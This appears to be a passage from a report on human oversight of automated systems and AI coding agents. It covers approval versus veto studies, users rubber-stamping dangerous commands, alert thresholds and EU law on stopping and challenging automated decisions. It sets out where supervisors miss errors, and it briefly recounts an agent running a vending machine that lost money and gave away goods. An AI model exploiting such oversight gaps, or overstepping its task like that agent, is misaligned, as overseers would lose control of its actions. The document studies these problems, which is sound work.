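Roles are less precise about what a user's silence means and how she learns of actions. A user who has ten minutes to veto an action has more power than an observer, but the action can go ahead without her approval. A user who receives a report of every action and a user who has to open a log could both be called observers. A company that makes its staff observers would still have to tell them whether they will receive reports or must check the log.

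## How often people stop a wrong action

The scale describes what a supervisor can do, but a supervisor who has the facts, enough time and a working stop control may still let a wrong action through. Most research on how often this happens tests approval (level 5). Far fewer studies test a veto (level 6), so conclusions about vetoes depend partly on how well the approval results apply to them.

### What pilots prefer

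In the 1990s, Wesley Olson and Nadine Sarter surveyed 206 airline pilots about approval, management by exception and full automation. The pilots strongly preferred approval, in which the automation asks first, mostly because it left them in control. Reynolds (2009) recounts in *The Effect of Pilot and Air Traffic Control Experiences* that their preference moved toward management by exception when workload was high, time was short or the task mattered less. About 78% said that automation had surprised them at some point, and many found it too easy or too difficult to override, or both.

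These preferences are reasonable. A pilot with no time to answer wants the system to act without waiting, and a mistake in an unimportant task does little harm. But time pressure also makes pilots worse at noticing a wrong action, so they are most willing to let the system act without their approval when they are least likely to catch its errors. Olson and Sarter went on to test whether requiring approval would help at such moments.

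### Agreeing to the wrong descent

In *Management by consent in human-machine systems* (Olson and Sarter, 2001), 30 professional Boeing 757 pilots each flew eight simulated descents in a type of aircraft they knew, while responding to instructions from air traffic control. The system needed their consent to act. Every descent contained a different conflict that should have made the pilot refuse or intervene. The pilots often failed to detect the conflicts, especially under time pressure, and so let the proposed actions go ahead.

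*Informed consent in distributed cognitive systems* (Olson and Sarter, 1999) defines the two kinds of conflict the pilots faced. In a goal conflict, the instruction is wrong for the situation, for example an order to "descend" to an altitude above the aircraft. In an implementation conflict, the instruction is fine but the automation carries it out in a way the pilot does not expect. The pilots were particularly bad at catching implementation conflicts, especially when the automation did more than they expected.

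*Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation* (Olson, 2001) gives an example of how a pilot can miss a wrong action by the automation. When a pilot changes the landing runway in the flight computer, some computers delete all the altitude limits stored for the approach, on the assumption that the aircraft will now land from the other direction. If the new runway is parallel to the old one, the controller still expects the aircraft to keep to those limits. The pilot confirms that the new runway is in the computer and has no reason to look for a deletion.

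Olson calls this monitoring by expectation. Pilots of highly automated aircraft no longer scan all their instruments in turn. They look at particular displays to confirm that the system is doing what they asked. This works well for noticing that the system has done too little, but badly for noticing that it has done something extra. Poor displays add to the problem. In one simulator study that Olson cites, nearly a quarter of the pilots who opened the page with the information they needed still missed the error, because the page was cluttered with similar-looking numbers.

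Time pressure makes people use less of the available information and settle on one strategy. Trust matters too. In *Supporting Coordination in Widely Distributed Cognitive Systems*, Olson (1999) found that pilots detected fewer conflicts if they had high trust in air traffic control, but also if they had little trust in the automation. A pilot who trusts the controller has less reason to question an instruction, which would explain the first result. The second is harder to explain, but it suggests that telling supervisors to distrust the system will not necessarily make them better at catching its mistakes.

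Convenience can also reduce what a supervisor knows. In a simulator study from 1999, a system automatically loaded air traffic controllers' instructions into the flight computer. According to Olson, pilots who used it were less aware of the aircraft's current state and less likely to notice an instruction to descend to an altitude above them. When the aircraft unexpectedly climbed, some of them lost time trying to fix the autopilot, which they wrongly thought was faulty.

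People who notice an error may still fail to stop it. In 1994 the copilot of an Airbus A300 approaching Nagoya, Japan, accidentally engaged a mode that makes the aircraft abandon its landing and climb. The pilots kept trying to land while the autopilot trimmed the nose upwards, and they could not work out why the aircraft was so hard to control. The autopilot's design at the time did not let them override it by pushing on the controls. The aircraft pitched up almost vertically, stalled and crashed, killing 264 people. Conflicts like this seem to be a minority of override problems. Olson cites a study of pilots of highly automated aircraft in which more than 75% of the reported problems with overriding involved reprogramming the system rather than taking manual control.

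### Approving out of habit

The pilots in these experiments had eight descents to judge, but people who supervise AI agents may have to judge hundreds of actions a day, nearly all of them harmless, and approval can become a habit. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, traditionally asked permission before running commands on a user's computer. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of these requests.

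The 97% approval rate does not prove that users were careless, since most of the commands were probably safe and a perfectly careful user might have approved as many. Users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented for approval, but the two rates measure different things. A user may reject a plan because she would rather solve the problem another way, whereas few people have a preferred way of listing the files in a folder. The high rejection rate shows that users read the plans, but it doesn't show that they would notice a dangerous step.

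To find out whether people catch dangerous commands, Anthropic had a research vendor hire 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not for what behaviour. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request was replaced with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it, with a margin of error of about two percentage points.

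The refusal rate also fell as sessions went on, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. This would happen if people gradually stopped reading the requests. But each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people, and those who got through 50 requests may have been faster and less careful from the start.

The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose if a command deleted something. A programmer whose own work was at risk might refuse more often. But the command was clearly dangerous, and many harmful actions are harder to recognize. The 13.6% figure is therefore a poor estimate of how often programmers in general catch errors, but it shows that a mandatory click can provide very little protection.

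People can get into the habit of approving requests without reading them because reading rarely changes the result. Suppose one request in 1,000 is dangerous and reading each one properly takes 20 seconds. A user must then read for about five and a half hours for every dangerous command she finds, and for almost all of that time she gets the same result as someone who clicks without looking. If she stops reading, the next several hundred approvals will probably turn out fine, so nothing corrects her.

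Anthropic found that 62% of users had at some point turned off permission checks or told the program not to ask again about a whole class of commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off. For those users, a product designed to wait for approval was acting without asking. An organization that counts such a tool as level 5 because of its default settings may be wrong about how its own staff use it.

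Anthropic responded by making automated checking the default in August 2026 for new sessions on its individual and team plans, so a program, rather than the user, reviews each action. The company sells the agent and benefits if people let it work for longer, but its figures reasonably support the change. The checker blocked 89% of the dangerous commands that the testers saw. Of the 116 it missed, the testers had refused six, so combining both reviews would have raised the share of blocked commands only from 89.0% to 89.6%. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Nothing in the experiment shows that they would do this well, although they might if such requests are rare enough to stand out.

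Psychologists had seen similar behaviour long before AI agents. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes simulated flights in which Linda Skitka and colleagues compared people with and without an automated aid. Some people with the aid followed a wrong prompt even though instruments they knew to be reliable contradicted it, which the researchers called an error of commission. Others made errors of omission, failing to respond to something the gauges showed because the aid had not prompted them. Both groups faced the same events that the aid did not flag, and the group with the aid was less vigilant.

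Approving a dangerous command is an error of commission, since the person acts on a wrong suggestion. Letting the veto window for a wrong action run out is closer to an error of omission, because the person does nothing. People using automated aids are prone to both, so replacing required approval with an optional veto does not by itself solve the problem.

### Why a veto might do worse, or better

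A system subject to veto goes ahead unless the supervisor objects, so a supervisor who stops checking may go unnoticed. If the system had to wait for approval, work would pile up and somebody would eventually complain. If the bank's analyst stops checking, her manager may take her lack of objections as a sign that the system is accurate.

Under a veto system, objecting also takes more effort than staying silent, whereas under an approval system "yes" and "no" each take about one click. A supervisor with a slight doubt will probably let the action proceed more often under a veto system, because she doesn't have to approve it explicitly.

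But a supervisor could also stop more wrong actions with a veto than with approval, because she doesn't spend time agreeing to the right ones. If the analyst receives 100 announcements and needs ten seconds to approve each one, approval takes nearly 17 minutes even if she reads nothing. Under veto she can use that time to study a few cases properly. She also never gets into the habit of clicking "yes", so any response she makes is likely to be deliberate.

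This advantage depends on her choosing the right cases. A veto does not by itself reduce the number of announcements, and she can ignore 100 messages that need no answer as easily as she can approve 100 requests. If she can tell from a one-line summary which blocks look odd, she can concentrate on those. Olson and Sarter's results give reason to doubt that she can, since the conflicts their pilots missed most often were those in which the automation did something extra that they had no reason to look for. A summary that lists only what she expects to see would hide the same errors. Announcing whole plans instead of single steps might work better, but it would probably help just as much when her approval is required.

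How good a veto has to be depends on how well approval works in the same job. Suppose a supervisor recognizes 90% of wrong actions when she examines them properly and always objects in time. To match the 13.6% of errors that approval caught in Anthropic's experiment, she would need to examine only about 15% of announcements, even if she chose them at random. If approval caught 77% of errors, she would have to examine 86%. Replacing approval with a veto may therefore make little difference where people already approve by reflex, but let many more errors through where they still read what they approve.

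### Direct comparisons in simulators

The figure of 77% comes from an experiment that compared the two arrangements. Reynolds had 24 university students supervise a simulated unmanned aircraft that photographed vehicles on the ground. A program marked which vehicles were threats and was right 80% of the time. Under approval, the student had to accept or correct the program's marks on each image. Under veto, the program's choice took effect after 15 seconds unless the student intervened, and a hold button restarted the countdown. Every student worked under both arrangements while also watching for intruding aircraft and a warning light.

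Reynolds compares the results with those of an earlier study by Wasson (2005), which used the same missions:

| Study | Accuracy under approval | Accuracy under veto | Time per image under approval | Time per image under veto |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wasson | 89% | 88% | 4.6 seconds | 6.0 seconds |
| Reynolds | 95.5% | 95.6% | 3.5 seconds | 3.7 seconds |

The students would have scored about 80% if they had left everything to the program. They scored 95.5% under approval, so they must have corrected at least 77% of its mistakes, and they did equally well under veto. Workload and situation awareness did not differ significantly either. *Effect of Pilot and Air Traffic Control Experiences* (Liu, Reynolds and colleagues, 2011) also reports no significant differences.

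The study found no difference in accuracy. It was small, but given how much the students' scores varied, the true difference is probably no more than about two percentage points in either direction. The main weakness is that the students treated the veto as if it were approval. None of them let the timer decide more than once. They processed the images themselves in under four seconds, and most found the automatic option more of a nuisance than a help. The experiment therefore shows that a veto does no harm when people answer everything anyway, but it could not show what happens when they leave decisions to the timer.

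The students also had good reasons to answer. The missions were short, most images were easy to judge, one in five of the program's choices was wrong, and the best performer won 100 dollars. In Wasson's study the prize was 20 dollars, and images took longer under veto than under approval. If that whole difference came from images left to the 15-second timer, people let the program decide about 13% of the time. People may therefore quickly become more likely to let the timer run out when they have less reason to respond, although the two studies also recruited different groups of people.

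Two experiments by Ruff and colleagues also compared approval with veto for unmanned aircraft. In the first, from 2002, approval produced better performance and awareness of the situation. Accounts of the second, from 2004, differ. Reynolds writes that the veto led to poorer performance and a higher workload, while Cummings and Mitchell, in *Operator Scheduling Strategies in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, write that there was no difference. The direct comparisons therefore range from no difference to an advantage for approval.

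### When people have a veto and use it

Pilots can answer quickly when an announcement is clear and urgent. In *Varying Levels of Automation on UAS Operator Responses to Traffic Resolution Advisories*, Kenny and Fern had six licensed pilots fly a simulated unmanned aircraft through the busy airspace around Los Angeles. When a collision-avoidance system told the pilot to climb or descend, a box offered to change the altitude automatically. The pilot could accept or reject the change, and the system made it if the pilot did not respond within five seconds.

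The pilots responded to 96% of the instructions, in 3.45 seconds on average. When they had to enter the new altitude themselves, they took more than ten seconds. Five seconds was enough partly because they had little to work out beyond a short instruction about one aircraft. The automatic change always followed that instruction correctly, so the experiment measured how fast the pilots answered but gave them no faulty changes to catch. It also had no condition in which the change needed their approval, so it can't show whether they would have answered differently if silence had prevented the change.

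The pilots' responses were not always helpful, either, as they complied with only about 90% of the instructions in this condition. Across the conditions that required a response, the reasons for not complying included believing that no collision would occur, turning instead of changing altitude, and accidentally entering the wrong altitude. A supervisor with a veto can stop right actions as well as wrong ones, so a full assessment has to count both.

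Cummings and Mitchell came closer to testing whether people veto a wrong action. Twelve participants each supervised four simulated aircraft attacking a list of targets, with one of four levels of automation. At the highest level, the computer armed and fired the weapons by itself, but a coloured box appeared up to 30 seconds beforehand so that the supervisor could veto. Some targets came off the list during the mission. A red message and a sound announced each change, and attacking that target from then on was an error.

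*Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies* (Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan, 2005), the full report of the experiment, reports that participants destroyed a total of one target they should have spared in the quieter session and seven in the busier one. Each participant had at most two chances to make this error in the quieter session and three in the busier one, so the error rate rose from at least 4% of the chances to at least 19%. The effect of workload was statistically significant, though these totals combine all four levels of automation.

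The participants with the veto made more of these errors than those at the two middle levels, although they understood the current situation best because they had fewer tasks and more time to watch. Cummings and Mitchell take the errors as a sign of complacency, in that the participants were content to let the computer fire and did not check its choices against the updated list. They conclude that a veto may not be suitable for releasing weapons, even though the veto group performed well overall.

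But the evidence for complacency is weak. Each level had only three participants, so one inattentive person could have produced the pattern, and the difference between the levels was not statistically significant (p = 0.878). The participants who had to arm and fire everything by hand also made more errors than the middle groups, even though they had no computer to become complacent about. They may have been too busy to keep up with the messages.

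The experiment also did not test approval. At the level closest to it, the computer suggested changes to the timetable, but the supervisor still did the arming and firing. Cummings and Mitchell treat this level as roughly equivalent to the approval condition in Ruff's work, and it produced the worst overall performance. The main cause was a display that highlighted future busy periods, which led participants to keep rearranging the schedule while their aircraft waited. This is a good reason to test such displays carefully, but it doesn't show whether approval or a veto stops more wrong attacks.

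### Measuring it at the bank

None of these experiments reproduces the bank's situation, in which an analyst sees announcements all day, nearly all of them are right, and each action goes ahead unless the analyst objects. The students in Reynolds's experiment worked for a short time, could win a prize, and encountered an error in about one image in five. Anthropic's testers encountered a single dangerous command among many harmless ones, which is more realistic, but commands ran only if the testers approved them.

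The bank could adapt Anthropic's method to a veto by inserting invented cases among the real announcements, each with a mistake that a careful analyst should recognize, and counting how many the analyst vetoes before the window closes. The invented blocks would never take effect, so no customer would be harmed. With 100 such cases, the bank could estimate the share she catches to within about ten percentage points and use that estimate in the break-even calculation for acting on silence.

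The cases should arrive at both busy and quiet times, and both early and late in a shift, because the averages in these experiments don't show the large differences between such conditions. Some should contain an unexpected extra action, such as a block that also freezes the customer's card, since the 757 pilots were most likely to miss that kind of error. The bank should also insert a few correct blocks that look suspicious, because an analyst who vetoes everything would catch every planted mistake but also let real fraud through.

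## When a supervisor should step in

The experiments on catching errors mostly gave people one proposed action at a time. A supervisor who watches a continuing process must also decide when to step in. If she acts at the first odd sign, the trouble might have passed by itself, but if she waits until she is sure, it may be too late to do much. Sidney Dekker and David Woods found both problems when they asked air traffic controllers to try out a job that did not yet exist.

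### An aircraft without a radio

In the 1990s, aviation planners in the US and Europe wanted to let pilots choose their own routes and keep their own distance from other aircraft. Controllers would no longer direct every flight but would step in only when something went wrong, an arrangement called management by exception. No such airspace existed, so Dekker and Woods (1999), in *To Intervene or not to Intervene*, invented incidents for it. They brought together four working controllers, an airline pilot and a flight dispatcher, who plans and follows flights for an airline. The six prepared with made-up pages from future handbooks, then used a still picture of a radar screen to work out together what to do, with no time limit.

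In the incident that Dekker and Woods describe in detail, two streams of traffic cross. One aircraft reports that it is starting to climb, and then its radio and altitude reporting fail. Its last reported height was about 33,000 feet, but it could now be thousands of feet higher. Its destination is also uncertain, because the crew might continue to their home base as planned, where the airline has its own mechanics, or land at the nearest suitable airport.

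One controller proposed taking control of all the incoming aircraft and spacing them five miles apart. The others objected that this would be a "mad scramble" and might use twice the space needed. They next considered having every pilot announce each manoeuvre before making it, but a busy controller could not listen to them all. Taking control of only the leading aircraft seemed dangerous, because nobody knew what the ones behind would do. A general warning would not help much either, because nobody knew where the silent aircraft was going. The controllers finally left the decision to the incoming pilots, who they thought would see the silent aircraft better on their collision-avoidance displays. But those displays might not have shown the aircraft's height, because its altitude reporting was out.

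The controllers had to decide when to step in, how many aircraft to take over, and how much freedom to take from each, and each choice limited the others. Early on, nobody knows which aircraft the problem will affect, so an early intervention has to cover many of them. This slows traffic, overloads the controller and annoys pilots who see no reason for it. By the time it is clear which aircraft are in danger, the controller can give detailed orders to only a few, while others nearby still steer themselves. Dekker and Woods call this a double bind and argue that training cannot remove it.

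Six people and one deliberately difficult incident cannot show how often controllers would be trapped like this. But the participants still couldn't agree on a good plan, even though having no deadline should have made it easier to find one. Dekker and Woods report the same trade-offs in their other incidents, including thunderstorms and a loss of cabin pressure.

Experience may not teach a controller much about when to step in. After a late intervention that only just works, she steps in earlier next time. But an early intervention removes the evidence of whether it was necessary, so she may gradually go back to waiting. The bank's analyst gets better feedback, because when she vetoes a block, the payment goes out, and the customer will probably complain if it was fraud.

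### Anomalies and exceptions

Dekker and Woods say some of the confusion comes from using one word for two things. An anomaly is a departure from what is normal or expected in the process itself, such as an aircraft losing its radio. An exception is a judgement that the people or machines in charge are handling the situation badly, or soon will be. Taylor's assistant, who marked unusual figures for the manager, was looking for anomalies.

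At the bank, a payment of 900 euros to a six-day-old account is an anomaly. The fraud system is meant to handle it, and if it does so properly, the analyst has no reason to step in. The anomaly becomes an exception if the system blocks the payment after the customer has confirmed it by telephone. An exception can also occur without an unusual payment, such as when the system starts blocking ordinary rent payments.

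To recognize an exception, a supervisor has to know what the machine is already doing about the problem. Dekker and Woods cite a 1976 report on the Hoogovens steelworks in the Netherlands, where supervisors could see little of what a new automatic control system was doing. They did not know whether it was already correcting a fault or whether stepping in would interfere, so they often let faults get worse.

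### Where to set the alarm

A computer could watch for trouble and alert the supervisor, but its designer has to decide in advance how much trouble sets off the alert. The designer then faces the same dilemma as the controllers, without seeing the case. Computers are also much better at measuring an anomaly, such as the distance between two aircraft, than at judging how well the pilots will deal with it.

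Suppose a company's AI agents carry out 1,000 jobs a day, and 20 of them will do damage unless the supervisor intervenes. A monitoring program alerts her when an agent has failed at several steps in a row. Most agents that fail twice recover by themselves, but an agent that has failed six times may already have tried something destructive. The table uses invented figures to compare alerts after two failures with alerts after six.

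| Alert after | Alerts | False alarms | Harmful jobs missed | Harmful jobs flagged | Flagged in time to prevent damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two failures | 200 | 181 | 1 | 19 | 19 |
| Six failures | 30 | 16 | 6 | 14 | 5 |

If she could check all 200 alerts, the lower threshold would give her a chance to prevent damage in 19 jobs instead of five. But at three minutes each, the alerts would take ten hours. If she has two and a half hours a day, she can check 50 of them. Unless the harmful jobs stand out, she will find about a quarter of the 19, or roughly five. That is no better than the higher threshold, whose alerts come too late to prevent more. An alert after four failures might do better than either, but moving the threshold always trades late or missed cases for false alarms. Reducing both requires a better signal than a count of failures.

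The three minutes don't include the time she needs to get back to what she was doing when the alert arrived. *Agentic Coding Needs Proactivity, Not Just Autonomy* (2026) cites research in which programmers took 10 to 15 minutes to recover from an on-screen interruption if they were fixing a bug, and 30 to 60 minutes if they were working on architecture or security. Recovering from 181 false alarms at ten minutes each would take the recipients about 30 hours in total.

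Cursor, which makes a coding tool, reduces interruptions by letting the agent respond to a blocked action before involving the user. A classifier reviews the actions that need judgement and blocks about 4% of them. It sends its explanation to the agent, which can often find a safer way to do the job. Users are interrupted in only about 7% of chats in this mode, but that figure doesn't measure how many harmful actions the classifier lets through.

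Dekker and Woods also object that threshold alarms give the machine full control until the alarm sounds and the person full control afterwards, so the two never work on the problem together. They would prefer a machine that keeps reporting how much effort it needs to stay on target. A coding agent could show, for example, that it is on its fourth attempt at a test that it usually passes at once. The supervisor could then ask about the difficulty before deciding whether to step in. Dekker and Woods did not test this proposal, and it would require the supervisor to look at the reports.

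### What experienced users of AI agents do

Programmers who use AI agents face this choice many times a day. Anthropic studied how they handle it in Claude Code in late 2025 and early 2026, when the product still asked permission for each action by default. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let it run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for users with 750 sessions. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.

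These users were moving from approval towards management by exception, but without a veto window. With automatic approval, the agent does not wait after announcing an action, so an interruption works like a stop button.

Anthropic's interpretation is that experienced users stop approving each step and instead watch the work, stepping in when something goes wrong. The increase in interruptions does show that many of them are still watching. But newcomers can stop an action by refusing it when the agent asks, while users who no longer approve each action have to interrupt. Some of the increase may therefore come from interruptions replacing refusals.

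But experienced users may also run into more problems that call for an interruption. Anthropic acknowledges that they may take on harder tasks, and it found that people interrupt more often when tasks are more complex. Among its own staff, interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. That suggests people step in less when there is less to correct. People also interrupt for reasons other than correcting the agent. Anthropic had Claude sort the reasons for 500,000 interruptions. In 32% the user supplied missing technical context or a correction, in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user had enough help to continue alone.

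The number of interruptions per minute also depends on how long turns last. If experienced users' turns were twice as long as newcomers', interrupting 9% of them would mean slightly fewer interruptions per minute than newcomers make.

A survey of 203 developers casts some doubt on the idea that people generally monitor more carefully when they grant more autonomy. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, found that developers who gave their agents more autonomy also approved actions without close review more often. Even among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. However, the survey relies on self-reports, and approving an action is not the same as interrupting one.

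An experienced user can also interrupt more accurately than a newcomer and still miss more bad turns. Suppose 60 of a newcomer's 1,000 turns need stopping, and she interrupts 50 turns, 40 of them rightly. An experienced user does harder work, in which 180 of 1,000 turns need stopping, and he interrupts 90, 80 of them rightly. About 89% of his interruptions are justified, compared with 80% of hers, but he misses 100 bad turns and she misses 20. Interruption rates cannot distinguish this case from a real improvement in supervision, because they leave out the bad turns that nobody stopped.

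Interruption counts also miss most corrections. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to publish their logs. Users interrupted 4.5% of turns. In another 45.7%, they pushed back afterwards by correcting the agent, rejecting its work or reporting a failure. When users objected, they usually did so after seeing the result, much as a supervisor reacts to after-the-fact notice.

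Users' acceptance of results is as hard to interpret as their interruptions. In sessions where the agent wrote nearly all the code, users kept 65% of its lines, compared with 56% when they shared the writing. Baumann and colleagues note that the agent's work may have been better or the users less critical. It seems more likely that users were less critical, because the code from those sessions introduced about 3.2 times as many security vulnerabilities per line as the jointly written code, although the projects may also have differed.

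### Predicting when users will step in

If an agent could predict when its user would want to step in, it could pause at those moments and otherwise leave her alone. Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues (2026) tried to build such a predictor for web-browsing agents in *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*. They recorded 20 people doing 20 tasks each with an agent, such as finding a flight within a budget. People stepped in to correct mistakes, to help with menus and pages the agent could not manage, and to add preferences they had not mentioned. Some users thought of naming a brand of toothpaste only when they saw the agent choosing one. An alarm for errors would not have gone off at that point, because the agent was doing what they had asked.

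People also differed in how they stepped in. Some made brief corrections early and handed control back, some kept taking turns with the agent, some waited until late and finished the task themselves, and some hardly ever intervened. A threshold that suits one group would irritate or fail another.

Guo and colleagues then trained models to predict, at each step, whether the user would intervene. Users intervened in about 15% of the test steps, so a program that never predicts an intervention is right 85% of the time but misses every one. The best trained model was also right 85% of the time, but it caught some interventions. On a measure of timing that runs from 0 to 1, it scored 0.30, compared with 0.15 for a program that predicts an intervention at every step, which catches them all but is wrong 85% of the time. General-purpose models from 2025 did no better, though newer ones might.

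When the researchers built their predictor into a working agent, 16 people rated it 36.8% higher on average than earlier users had rated the version without it. Twelve of the 16 had never used the earlier version, and people may like an agent that doesn't ask before doing harm. A model trained on users' behaviour also learns when people step in rather than when they should. If a user overlooks an error, the model learns that it didn't need to ask at that moment.

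### Seeing enough without constant watching

Agents often work for a few minutes at a time. *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave* (Pu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) found that this is awkward for the people supervising them. Of the 12 daily users interviewed, ten often watched the agent to catch wrong assumptions, and one had stopped an agent that was looking in the wrong folder. But most found the record of the agent's work unreadable and felt they were wasting time. If they switched to something else, they lost track of the job.

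Pu and colleagues built a side panel that lists choices the agent has made without instructions, such as a formula for how many dishes a party needs. In a test with 16 people, the share of waiting time spent in other browser tabs fell from 35% to 13%. The panel also helped people notice what they had left out of their own instructions, although they reported higher mental workload. The test measured where their attention went, so we don't know whether they would stop more wrong actions.

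A list of an agent's assumptions can reveal guesses that users easily miss in a record of its steps. In one of Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' tasks, an agent calculated what a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium. For six users, the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it, and only three of them noticed. In a later study, participants recognized 65% of wrong answers when the display listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, but only 39% when it showed a flowchart of the agent's steps. But the tasks differed between displays, and the finished version, described earlier, did not meaningfully improve accuracy.

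Supervisors may also misjudge their own attention. In interviews with 12 people about their everyday use of AI, *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) found that participants could describe times when they had checked less carefully but might not recognize such a lapse as it happened. A supervisor who plans to step in "when something looks wrong" may therefore not realize that she has stopped checking.

A supervisor can avoid the dilemma by stepping in before the work begins. According to *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), developers revise plans with their agents and suggest solutions in advance, so that the agents avoid problems the developers expect. In another of Dekker and Woods's incidents, the controllers similarly found it easier to tell aircraft in general where not to go than to direct each one.

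A supervisor can also step in by pausing the system, without taking over. The controllers' early options had such large drawbacks partly because aircraft cannot stop in the air while someone thinks. A programmer can usually pause an agent that is editing files, and loses little by doing so for a minute to check even a slight suspicion. Pausing is much less useful once the agent has started sending emails or transferring money.

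## What the law requires on stopping, notice and challenge

The Sheridan-Verplank scale has only one "human", who is told about an action and may be able to stop it. But when a programmer pauses an agent, the people whose money or messages it handles may not know that it exists. The law treats these roles separately: rules on human oversight concern the supervisor, who needs the means to stop or correct a system, while rules on automated decisions concern the affected person, who needs to be told of a decision and have a way to object.

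A bank can satisfy one set of rules and fail the other. Its analyst might have an hour to veto each block while customers get no notice, or every customer might receive a letter and a right of appeal while nobody at the bank can stop the system.

### What Article 14 requires

The EU's most detailed rule on supervisors is Article 14 of the AI Act, which covers high-risk systems such as those for credit scoring. Providers must design these systems so that people can "effectively" oversee them in use. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, supervisors must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, watch for faults, interpret the output correctly, and remain aware that people tend to rely on it too much. They must also be able to disregard, override or reverse an output in any particular situation, and to stop the system safely with a stop button or something similar.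 These requirements apply "as appropriate and proportionate", so providers have some room to decide how much oversight a given system needs.

The Article does not mention vetoes or notices and sets no minimum time for a supervisor to respond. A veto seems to meet the requirement that someone can override an output, provided they have enough time to use it. If a lender's system announces each refusal to staff and sends it thirty seconds later, they have hardly any time to read the case, so it would be difficult to argue that they oversee the system effectively. Even with ample time, a veto is not enough, because it cancels one action and the Article also requires a way to halt the whole system.

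It is less clear whether after-the-fact notice satisfies the Act. The word "reverse" suggests that it does at least sometimes, since people mostly reverse things that have already taken effect. A lender, for example, can reopen a wrongly refused application the next morning. But the Act also classes systems that rank emergency calls as high-risk, and a supervisor who learns an hour later that the system ranked a heart attack too low may be too late to prevent the harm. The Act requires oversight to match the system's risks, autonomy and context of use, so after-the-fact notice could be adequate for the lender but not for the ambulance service.

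Notice on request is the hardest of the three to defend. A supervisor has to be able to "duly monitor" the system and detect anomalies, and keeping a log that nobody opens does not achieve that. A lender that checked a random sample of the logged decisions every week would have a better argument.

The Act also doesn't set a minimum share of errors that supervisors must catch. Even if a provider supplies every control and warns supervisors about over-reliance, the supervisors might stop only one wrong action in seven, as the testers did in Anthropic's experiment with dangerous commands. Courts have yet to decide whether "effectively" refers to the controls or to what people achieve with them. The second reading fits the Article's stated aim of preventing or minimising harm, but it would require providers to test supervisors as well as software.

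For remote biometric identification, such as recognizing faces in a crowd, the Act does set a level, which is approval before action. At least two competent people must separately verify and confirm a match before anyone acts on it. If each wrongly confirms 20% of false matches, and their errors are independent, both will confirm only 4%. Two people looking at the same blurred photograph will probably make some of the same mistakes, so the real figure would be higher. EU or national law can waive the second check as disproportionate for police, border, migration and asylum authorities.

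### When the duties begin

Article 14 is not yet binding. It was due to apply to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation that came into force on 27 July postponed it. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, including those used in credit assessment, employment and education, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices and machinery.

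According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a stand-alone system on the market before December 2027 comes under the high-risk rules only if someone substantially modifies it afterwards. A lender could therefore buy a scoring system in November 2027 and run it for years without the controls in Article 14. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if no one modifies them.

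Many AI agents will fall outside Article 14. Gardhouse and colleagues point out that most agents count as AI systems under the Act but are not necessarily high-risk, which depends mainly on what people use them for. They describe an agent that ran a vending machine at the Wall Street Journal's offices, lost more than 1,000 dollars and gave away a PlayStation. Running a vending machine is not a high-risk use under the Act, so Article 14 would not require the newspaper to be able to stop the agent. Gardhouse and colleagues also think the Act's approach to oversight poorly suits systems meant to work largely without people. An agent can do damage through a long series of actions that each look acceptable, and the power to override one output is then of limited use.

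### The EU's ban on automated decisions

The affected person's rights come mainly from data protection law, which already applies. Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, describes Article 22 as a general ban with exceptions. Where an organisation relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the decision.

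The Court of Justice of the European Union confirmed that reading in its SCHUFA judgment of December 2023 (case C-634/21). A German woman, identified as OQ, was refused a loan after the credit agency SCHUFA gave the lender a poor score for her. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method but would not reveal how it weighted her data. It argued that it only produced information and that the lender made the decision.

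The Court held that calculating the score was an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the agency could avoid explaining the score by saying it had decided nothing, and the lender could explain little because it would not know how the score was calculated. The Court also treated Article 22 as a prohibition that applies whether or not the affected person invokes it. That matters for people who never learn that their refusal was automated, because if they had to invoke Article 22 themselves, those decisions would stand.

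Approval at level 5 therefore does not always take a decision outside Article 22. According to the German court that referred the case, banks refused a consumer loan almost every time the applicant's score was poor. The judgment gives no percentage at which reliance on a score becomes strong. The agreement rate alone could not show strong reliance, since careful staff may also agree with an accurate score nearly every time. A regulator would have to find out what the staff looked at and whether they could have decided otherwise.

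When a supervisor has a veto, some of a system's decisions may be "solely" automated and others not, depending on whether she reviewed them in time. The bank's analyst, for example, can read five of twenty announced blocks before the window closes. She has plausibly taken part in those five decisions, but nobody has taken part in the other fifteen, so Article 22 should apply to them if the blocks affect customers significantly enough. Unless the bank records which announcements she opened, it cannot tell which customers have the right to human intervention.

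### The UK's permission with safeguards

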